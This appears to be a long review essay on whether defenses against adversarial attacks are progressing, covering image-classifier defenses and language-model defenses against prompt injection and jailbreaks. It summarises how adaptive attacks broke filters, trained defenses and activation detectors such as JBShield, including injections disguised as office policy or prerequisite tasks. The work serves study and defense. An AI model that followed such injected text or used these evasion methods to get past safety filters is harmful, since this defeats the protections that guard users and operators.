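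One of the thirteen defenses was a real test of the 2018 diagnosis that hiding gradients is a basic flaw. Its designers deliberately set out to destroy the gradient. Each layer of their network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image made the output jump about. If the diagnosis was right, this defense should have failed, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because its success would have contradicted that view. Their attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, and the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 50% to 0.16%. By Lakatos's standard this is a confirmed novel prediction, since nobody had built this defense when the diagnosis came out. But the prediction came from researchers who were attacking defenses, and hadn't been absorbed by those building them.

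The warning had also done little to prevent another failure. A defense that combined several networks was reported to reach 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its designers denied that they were hiding gradients, pointing out that accuracy dropped as they allowed larger changes. But their own graph still showed nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could move by half the full brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture plain grey, so the true accuracy of a classifier with ten classes can't exceed about 10%. The measured accuracy was too high because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the computed gradients unreliable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and strengthened the attack's search, accuracy fell below 5%.

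The table compares claimed robust accuracy with robust accuracy under the later attack for five defenses from the 2018 and 2020 studies.

| Defense | Claimed | After the later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the largest values, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
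| Several networks with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |

*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), an essay published alongside the study, says that the expected answer to its title question had been "undeniably". Ten of the thirteen papers had seriously tried to break their own defense, which Carlini counts as a big improvement. But the defenses failed in the same way as those of 2018, and the attackers learned no deep new lesson from breaking them. Carlini was most worried that the papers discussed this known mistake and argued at length that they had avoided it, yet still made it.

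The essay blames the difficulty of testing defenses well and a shortage of qualified reviewers, who were too few for the fifty to a hundred defense papers each big conference was receiving. Designers also have little reason to attack their own work seriously, because they can't publish a broken defense. Carlini adds that reviewers encourage sweeping, false claims by rejecting modest papers that claim robustness only under a narrow threat model. These are faults in how the field rewards people. They would explain why researchers keep proposing bad defenses even if good ones are possible, which makes the charge of degeneration more serious in one way and weaker in another. The essay doesn't answer the question in its title.

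Better tools might make defenses easier to test. Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues later gave AI agents 51 working implementations of image defenses and asked them to write attacks. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of them, a figure now well out of date. The researchers also spent a few hours on each of 211 papers that came with code, and got only 46 to work. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

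### A defense that one minus sign broke

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called SABRE. It cleans an image before passing it to the classifier, and its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes breaking four successive versions of SABRE's code.

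SABRE's designers had tested the first version with a rough estimate of the gradient, although the true gradient was available. Carlini changed one line to use the true gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then added a step that rounded pixels with a supposedly smooth formula, but the formula's gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples nearly everywhere. Carlini used a stand-in for that step, and attacks on a CIFAR-10 model succeeded every time. On handwritten digits, where the new step made every pixel black or white, attacks succeeded only 21% of the time, but earlier researchers had reported 13% for the same kind of rounding without SABRE. The third version rounded pixels without smoothing. Carlini ignored the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again 0%.

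The fourth version had no rounding. Running the standard attack on it raised the classifier's accuracy to 100%, when an attack should lower it. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient raised accuracy, going the other way should lower it. He put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

SABRE's designers replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. This was a real misunderstanding of the term, but researchers had been publishing its standard definition for years. The designers also said that accuracy could rise under attack because SABRE filters noisier images more strongly, but this does not explain why accuracy collapsed when the attack's direction was reversed.

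In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Carlini showed a one-character break of a defense. The talk does not name the defense, but the details match SABRE's fourth version. Carlini complained that a top conference had published it even though researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in the field. One bad paper can't show that a whole field is degenerating, so Carlini also turned to the best work, describing progress there as a plateau. The talk sums up ten years and more than nine thousand papers as "very limited progress" on one small problem.

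### Two defenses on the checklist

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR defenses, is a better idea than its results suggest. Its designers started from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness then either leaves the code unchanged or flips a digit. Ordinary attacks cannot follow a gradient through the code, so the designers built an attack for it. They reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they also trained the network on their attack.

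The defense does well on the checklist's first question, about new predictions. If near-linear behaviour causes the problem, breaking it should help even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, and nobody had tested that with this encoding. But the prediction failed. The designers' own results already contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples borrowed from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and lowered accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made things worse. The designers did not narrow their published claim to escape the attack, so they pass the third question.

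In Lakatos's terms, thermometer encoding was theoretically but not empirically progressive. It failed either because the encoding hadn't made the network much less linear in practice or because linearity wasn't the main cause of adversarial examples, and researchers could still investigate which.

SABRE's repairs do badly on all three questions. Each one stopped the attack Carlini had just used, but the designers gave no reason to expect it to stop a different one, so there was no new prediction to confirm. The next small change to the code then defeated it. The claim also narrowed. The paper had called SABRE "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks", but according to Carlini, the designers said in correspondence that they meant it to resist only the attacks considered in the paper. They also ruled out attacks that don't use gradients, although an attacker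 who has the gradient is free to ignore it. At one stage they said rounding was a necessary part they had left out by accident, and then they removed it. This is about as clear a series of ad hoc repairs as the literature contains, even allowing for the account being Carlini's.

### Has defense work stalled?

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) agree with Carlini that the results are poor, and write that the development of defenses "has stalled". After a decade, they see no general remedy beyond additional training. But they put much of the blame on attackers and reviewers. They argue that since 2018 the field has given attackers unrealistic powers, such as full access to the model and unlimited queries, and expected defenses to be almost perfect against them. They also argue that reviewers suspect any new defense will break, so designers stop trying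 to improve defenses.

Their main example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. Even the less demanding version of the attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has the detection model's parameters and knows roughly 24,700 of a week's access records, whereas a doctor who sees twenty patients a day would come across about 140. Eykholt and colleagues also found that all 31 defenses of this kind in a widely used software library either filter the model's inputs or alter the model, and none protects the surrounding system. The researchers would rather watch for the unusual queries that an attacker has to make while preparing. This is a fair criticism of what the field chose to study, but it doesn't excuse the defenses described above, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access and were wrong.

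Scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, provide a way to check how far work has stalled. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, so that defenders cannot simply tune their models to the standard set (*RobustBench*, 2021). The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among models published in selected years, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255.

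| Year of publication | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

An undefended model scores 0%. The best score rose by about 22 points in the first two years but by only about 8 in the next four. The 2024 model still had the best score in April 2026. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, yet an attacker can still fool it on more than a quarter of the test pictures, which a child could label. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the best score is 42.7%.

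These models also make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On average, the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list classified about 12% fewer of the test images correctly than the best ordinary model, and nearly 8% fewer than ordinary models of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the 30 robust models averaged 73% accuracy on untouched images and 47% under attack, even though the limit on pixel changes was half that used for CIFAR-10.

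The old mistake also appears near the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse, published in 2024, adds an extra step to a network that someone else has already trained to be robust. It seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the extra step, the technique published in 2018, lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly below that of the model without the step. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 model and the best CIFAR-100 model. These losses are small compared with the collapses of 2018 and 2020, and the leaderboard lists the lower figures next to the higher ones.

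Researchers have at least made checking for masked gradients routine. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, automatically screens models for them before the main tests, in part by comparing white-box with black-box attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a November paper on adversarial training that takes less compute, runs all of AutoAttack's attacks partly to check for masked gradients and finds no sign of them. The paper reports 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network, 0.46 points more than the best earlier method of its kind.

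## The case for degeneration: repeated failures in language models

Before researchers began defending language models, work on image classifiers had already shown that a defense needs testing by someone who understands it and is trying to break it. Most of the newer defenses have survived such tests no better than the image defenses of 2018 did, which suggests that the field has not absorbed that lesson.

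### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test, releasing their results in October 2025 and publishing them at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. The fourteen researchers include Carlini and Tramèr from the image studies, and most work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They attacked twelve defenses from all four families. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

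Four kinds of attacker tried inputs and revised the most promising ones in different ways:

- A gradient attacker uses the model's own parameters to work out which words to change.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a second language model. It gets five tries at a target in each session, and training rewards it for the attempts that came closest.
- A search attacker keeps a pool of attempts and has a second language model write new ones based on them, with up to 800 queries per target.
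- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes. They watched an AI agent respond to their text and then reworded it.

The table shows the best-known automated result for each defense. Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat and travel bookings that contain planted text meant to divert it. The "earlier tests" column gives the designers' own results for Meta SecAlign and Data Sentinel. For the others, it gives the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dash means the paper has no comparable figure.

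| Defense | How it works | Earlier tests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by search | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | – | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training against injections | 2% | 96% |
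| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret second task | 0% | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | near zero | every case |

With no defense, the ready-made attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search attack succeeded every time. Spotlighting, Model Armor and PromptGuard therefore did little to stop even the ready-made attacks.

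The failures exposed some unstated assumptions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. A common kind of successful injection instead presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user, so repeating the request made no difference. Sander Schulhoff, whose guide Nasr and colleagues cite for prompt sandwiching, was one of the researchers who broke it.

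Filters depend on injections being recognisable. Many injections that got through read like routine office policy, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block real policies. PIGuard was the most resistant, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The two defenses that relied on secrets, Data Sentinel and MELON, did not protect much either. The attackers found text that changed the task while Data Sentinel's detector still repeated its key. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with it.

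A failure that reveals a hidden assumption can teach researchers something, as the hollow cube did for Euler's formula. These failures look more like degeneration because the attackers had to learn so little. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the search attack's output. Against the prompting defenses, they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defense. Tramèr and colleagues also needed no new techniques against image defenses in 2020.

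The results are less uniform on GPT-5 Mini, where the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, which is plausible but untested. They also write that prompting defenses add no robustness. The drop with Spotlighting seems to contradict this, although the search attack's results vary a lot from run to run.

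### People against programs

The best attack on an image classifier is usually a short program that takes little compute, but nobody has an equivalent for text. GCG, a standard gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, defense and model. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them. The participants succeeded on all 29, but there were hundreds of them and only one had to succeed on each combination. Three people attempted every combination. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The search attack therefore did about as well as a skilled person.

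Good tests therefore require a lot of resources, and many designers now rely on static evaluations or general-purpose attacks that they haven't adapted to their defense. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly worse" than adaptive testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade ago.

That is an exaggeration if Tramèr and colleagues counted correctly, since they found almost no image-defense papers with adaptive attacks in 2017. It is fairer to compare with 2020, when nearly all such papers included them. That comparison is still embarrassing for the field, because researchers had learned to run these tests and many stopped when the subject changed from images to text.

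### Eight more defenses, and what adapting adds

A few months before that study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompt-injection defenses on two small agents. Half of the 100 test cases were attempts to make the agent do something harmful, such as moving money, and half were attempts to make it leak private data. With no defense, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time against the agent built on Vicuna-7B and 9% against the one built on Llama 3 8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense tested on either agent.

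One of their comparisons isolates the effect of adapting an attack to the defense. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches much of the gibberish that gradient attacks produce. Against this filter, a standard gradient attack succeeded 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent, compared with 76% for one that was also optimized to keep its text plausible. On the Llama agent, the figures were 22% and 61%. A trained detector caught 61% of plain injections, but when injections were tuned to evade it, it caught only 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

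The attackers in this study had full access to small models and fitted a separate string to each test case. These advantages can't explain the whole pattern, because Nasr and colleagues' search attack needed no access to the agent's parameters and worked on much larger models.

Other testers have found smaller effects from adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate on a small Qwen model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, which had done well against fixed attacks, failed up to 50% of the time, far less often than in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The models and attacks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. The paper also proposes its own defense, and a weak attack would make both the new defense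 and the old ones look stronger than they are.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is harder to call degenerating, because its designers started from an explanation. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier defenses had not lasted because they relied on surface patterns and nobody understood why jailbreaks work. The team looked instead at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt.

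The researchers found one direction in these activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and called it the toxic concept. Another direction, the jailbreak concept, separates jailbreaks from the same kind of harmful request made openly. In their account, a model still represents a disguised request as harmful, but the jailbreak concept overrides this and leads the model to comply.

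JBShield scores each prompt on both concepts:

flag the prompt if toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂

When the defense flags a prompt, it strengthens the toxic concept in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model responds safely. Zhang and colleagues reported that the average attack success rate across five models and nine kinds of attack fell from 61% to 2%. They also reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B for an attack modified to interfere with the two concepts.

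Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that last test because the JBShield paper did not describe the modified attack in detail and its code was not public. They designed their own attack. A first version only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. The final version also lowered the toxic score, and it succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full defense. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the attack still beat the detector 44% to 64% of the time.

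These percentages exclude requests for which the attack never produced a candidate. Out of all 100 requests, the final attack and a simpler version that only lowered the toxic score each beat the detector on 47. Lowering the toxic score was apparently enough to get this result, and the final attack's percentage is higher only because it produced candidates for fewer requests.

JBShield's design rested on the assumption that every working jailbreak leaves the toxic concept active where JBShield measures it, and that assumption failed. It was a hidden lemma in Lakatos's sense, and it came directly from the designers' explanation of jailbreaks. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every prompt the final attack produced, but JBShield flags a prompt only when the toxic score is high too, so an attacker has to lower only one of them.

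Their explanation may hold in a weaker form. Derya and Sunar measured how closely the activations aligned with a direction linked to refusal. At layer 18, which the attack targeted, the attack prompts fell between harmless and harmful ones. By the final layer, layer 32, they had moved towards the harmful side. Perhaps the model still represents the harm, but a detector that checks one layer for each concept can miss it.

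Derya and Sunar built a replacement, called RTV, from this observation. RTV measures the alignment with refusal at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then calculates how far these numbers lie from the usual pattern for harmless prompts and from the usual pattern for openly harmful ones, allowing for how much each number normally varies:

flag the prompt if the smaller of the two distances > T

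The designers set T so that about 5% of ordinary prompts would exceed it. RTV is meant to detect prompts that resemble neither ordinary nor openly harmful ones. It can let an openly harmful prompt pass, since the model should refuse it anyway.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield. This proves little, because Derya and Sunar had studied that attack before designing RTV. The nine older kinds of attack are a better test, because RTV's calibration used no jailbreak examples, while JBShield had used 30 of each kind. RTV matched or beat JBShield on six of the nine and did worse on the other three. On one of those three, which uses a language model to write fluent prompts, RTV caught 58% and JBShield caught 77%.

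The designers also had reason to expect RTV to resist an attacker who knew all about it. To look harmless, a prompt has to restore the alignment that the attacker needs to disturb to stop the model from refusing. Their best attack on RTV supported this. It could easily get the model to comply, but it did so while evading the detector on only 7% of requests, and it took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

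By Lakatos's standard, this repair is progressive, because it came from a diagnosis of the earlier failure and tests supported some of its new predictions. But the tests were fairly easy. The designers ran the attacks themselves, on one model, and stopped each attempt after 600 steps. The average attempt used 514, so most ran out of steps, although the successful ones usually finished much sooner. Both attacks on RTV also tried only to make prompts look harmless. Neither tested whether a prompt could pass by looking openly harmful and still get an answer, so RTV may have a hidden lemma of its own.

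Derya and Sunar have not narrowed their claim to avoid an attack. They acknowledge that they have not tested RTV against attackers who can manipulate the model's internal representation of the words, a method that has beaten related detectors. Unlike JBShield, RTV does not require knowing the kind of attack in advance. If an outside attacker breaks RTV, the useful question will be whether attacks really face a conflict between looking harmless and avoiding refusal.

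### No best defense

If one line of defense were becoming better than the rest, it should outperform them against most attacks and on most models. Xu and colleagues tested five defenses against 13 attacks on two models, and measured the share of previously successful attempts that each defense stopped. Circuit Breakers stopped 97% of these attempts for one attack on Llama but only 23% on Mistral. For another attack, it stopped 29% on Llama and 80% on Mistral. Reminding the model of its safety rules stopped about 90% of attempts using a text-scrambling attack on Llama and none on Mistral.

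The most consistent defense was Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads activations. On both models, it stopped at least 96% of attempts using each of eleven attacks. It stopped between 20% and 49% of attempts using the other two, one of which spreads a request over a long conversation while the other translates it into other languages. All thirteen are general-purpose attacks rather than ones designed to target this filter. The reported results for JBShield, which also reads activations, changed a great deal once attackers targeted its detector.

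Xu and colleagues write that defensive efforts "lag far behind attacks". They list 34 attacks and 20 defenses, but a count of papers is poor evidence, since one good defense could make many attacks obsolete. Their results for undefended models partly count against degeneration. The average success rate of the 13 attacks was 59% on GPT-3.5, released in 2023, but 17% on o1-mini and 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Something in how OpenAI and Anthropic trained or protected those models helped. But the average was 62% on Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, so the improvement was not general.

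### Stacking defenses

Since no defense is best everywhere, an obvious response is to use several. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, studied 19 attacks and 15 defenses and also found that no defense was best overall. The most secure combination they tested has two filters on the input, a safety reminder in the prompt and three filters on the output. It reduced the success of five representative attacks by an average of 97.4% on two older models. Answer quality fell by 9%, and each response took about two seconds longer.

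Luo and Han tried the same combination on two newer small models, with mostly new harmful requests. Attack success fell by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combination also rejected about 8% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

In theory, stacking filters should work because an attack gets through only if every filter misses it. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, their miss rates multiply, so two filters that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss 9%.

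Luo and Han's figures allow a rough check of this theory. Three of their output filters, used alone, left 33.0%, 29.2% and 32.8% of the original attack success. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three together should leave about 3.2%:

0.330 × 0.292 × 0.328 ≈ 0.032

They actually left 13.3%, about four times as much. A pair of input filters left 17.7%, and a pair of output filters left 16.3%. If the two pairs failed independently, together they would have left 2.9%, but they left 5.4%. These figures are averages over several attacks with repeated attempts, so they need not multiply exactly. Still, the filters seem to miss some of the same attacks, and filters that do the same job seem to have more of these misses in common.

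The attacks in this test also weren't designed to beat the stack. Luo and Han chose them by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defenses. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks that all the filters miss.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that evading several detectors with different mechanisms is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one detector. Adding a detector can't make an attack easier, but it may not make it harder if the same wording passes both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through several guardrails combined. But Zhan and colleagues found that a string tuned to beat one defense usually worked best against that defense, so combining defenses would at least give attackers more to do.

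Stacking defenses amounts to a theory when the designer can say in advance which attacks each layer will miss and why another layer will catch them. Adding a filter after each failure is just a series of repairs. Luo and Han's work falls between the two. They chose combinations by their results and didn't explain why the layers should complement one another, but they correctly predicted that the combinations would work on new models. The prediction was modest because they reused the same five attacks.

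### How far the evidence reaches

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers as much computing power as they wanted, because they were testing whether each defense could fail, not how much computation that would take. This matters less than it may seem, because the search attack typically needed only 14 to 46 queries when it beat a defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feedback was a more important advantage, since the attacker could see how the agent responded and, for filters, how confident the filter was. Someone who hides text in a stranger's email usually sees neither, although they might be able to practise on their own copy of the system.

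A broken defense can also slow attackers down, but contest results are hard to interpret on this point. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. In another task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants probably put in different amounts of effort, which could also have affected the MELON result.

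The twelve defenses can't be ranked from these results. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense with the attack they thought most likely to beat it, on a benchmark the defense's designers had used or a similar one. PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100% come from different tasks, models and attackers.

Nasr and colleagues also chose the defenses to cover a range of techniques, but they left out an important one. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, an agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't change the plan. They skipped these designs because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped to design CaMeL, so an independent team would be better placed to test it.

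Because of this omission, the charge of degeneration applies mostly to robust training and filters, including those built on secrets. The few adaptive tests of system design have gone better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the output check was the only defense that held, letting nothing through in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small, preliminary test of a defense that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to the defense and 2.6% afterwards.

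## The case for progress: explanations that predicted something new

Most of the defenses in the record so far have failed, but by Lakatos's standard a research programme can progress through its failures. Several explanations of how image classifiers and language models fail, or resist attack, have made new predictions that tests at least partly confirmed.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a practical way to tackle the min-max problem, in which the defender minimizes the loss that the attacker maximizes. The defender uses the current model's gradients to alter each batch of training images in ways that increase the loss, updates the model on the altered images, and repeats.

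A model trained this way might learn to defeat the particular search used in training but remain vulnerable to a better one. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs. If they were right, a model trained to resist their attack should also resist gradient-based attacks that weren't used in training.

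That was a bold prediction in 2017, because networks trained on a simpler one-step attack had learned to resist that attack but few others. The team published its models and invited other researchers to break them. In its own tests, the CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack. The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported 47% accuracy for the method under attack, while most of the other defenses in that study failed.

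Adversarial training survived because it doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. An attacker can still follow the gradients, and doing so fools the model on about half of the images. Training has made such images rarer, which is all its designers claimed. *Obfuscated Gradients* also points out that the method was hard to apply to large collections such as ImageNet, and that training on one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. Researchers have since trained many robust ImageNet models, but protection against other kinds of change is still limited.

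Mądry and colleagues also expected larger networks to do better. Their smallest networks, when trained against the strong attack, sometimes put every image in the same class. The best score on CIFAR-10 has since risen from 44.0% to 73.7% with larger networks and much more data. But their hope that robust networks might be "within current reach" has not come true.

A more precise forecast came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results:

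loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants, though B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The researchers left two image generators out of the fit to test how well the formula extrapolates, and they report that it predicts untried combinations accurately. They used it to plan the model that still led RobustBench in April 2026.

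The formula also implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the paper's best model needed. No better score appeared for two years, which fits the forecast that nobody would get far ahead by scaling alone, although few teams may have tried. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer looked like the objects they were labeled as.

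### A guarantee from random noise

Random resizing and similar tricks failed as defenses because an attacker could average over the randomness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used randomness to prove that no attack below a certain size can succeed.

Their method starts with any classifier f. To classify an image, it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, records f's answer, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier, g, gives whichever answer came up most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up.

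An attacker who alters the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that f must give mostly the same answers on both. The worst case for the defender is a classifier f whose boundaries are flat and lie at right angles to the change. Even then, a change of length d lowers the leading answer's probability only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and raises the runner-up's only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The two answers tie when these expressions are equal, and solving for d gives the certified radius:

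R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, and f gives the right answer on 90% of noisy copies and the same wrong answer on the other 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No attack can alter g's answer if the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes is less than 0.64.

In the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, a 3 that scores −5 lies 5/1.4, or about 3.57, from the boundary, because the 784 weights of size 0.05 have a combined length of 1.4. Cohen and colleagues show that their formula gives exactly this distance for linear classifiers. For other classifiers, they prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. Earlier teams had proved weaker guarantees for the same method.

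For a neural network, p_A and p_B have to be estimated by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of error, which the user can choose. Apart from that chance of error, the theorem predicts the failure of attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also assumes nothing about f, so it was expected to work for networks too large for other kinds of proof. Exact methods had only reached networks with about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. The table shows how many of these pictures smoothed classifiers provably get right when an attacker can make a change of a given length.

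| Length of change | Provably correct | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other kinds of noise would protect against other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) supports this, describing later methods that certify regions of different shapes. Other researchers combined smoothing with adversarial training and certified robustness to larger changes. The overview also mentions a series of negative results about what smoothing can do.

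### Images that look mislabeled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data. Many researchers had regarded them as accidents, caused by limited training data or the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. During training, a classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label. Some patterns, such as ears and tails, survive small changes to the image. Others, which the paper calls non-robust features, also predict the label well, but an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for people to notice.

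If this is right, a network should be able to learn from non-robust features alone. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for a different class, and then labeled it as that class. In one version, they gave all images from the same class the same wrong label, such as "deer" for every cat. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabeled. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

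A classifier that had learned only what people see would call cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version with randomly chosen wrong labels, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Traces of ordinary features in the altered images may have raised the 63.3% slightly, but in the "deer" version they would have pushed the classifier towards wrong answers.

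Ilyas and colleagues published the hypothesis and the experiment together, so outsiders cannot tell which came first. The result is still novel in Lakatos's sense, because viewing adversarial examples as accidents gave no reason to expect it. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and again found that networks learn from the seemingly mislabeled images.

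The hypothesis also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Network designs that learn more from the images that look mislabeled should therefore be easier to fool with attacks made for another network, and this held across five designs.

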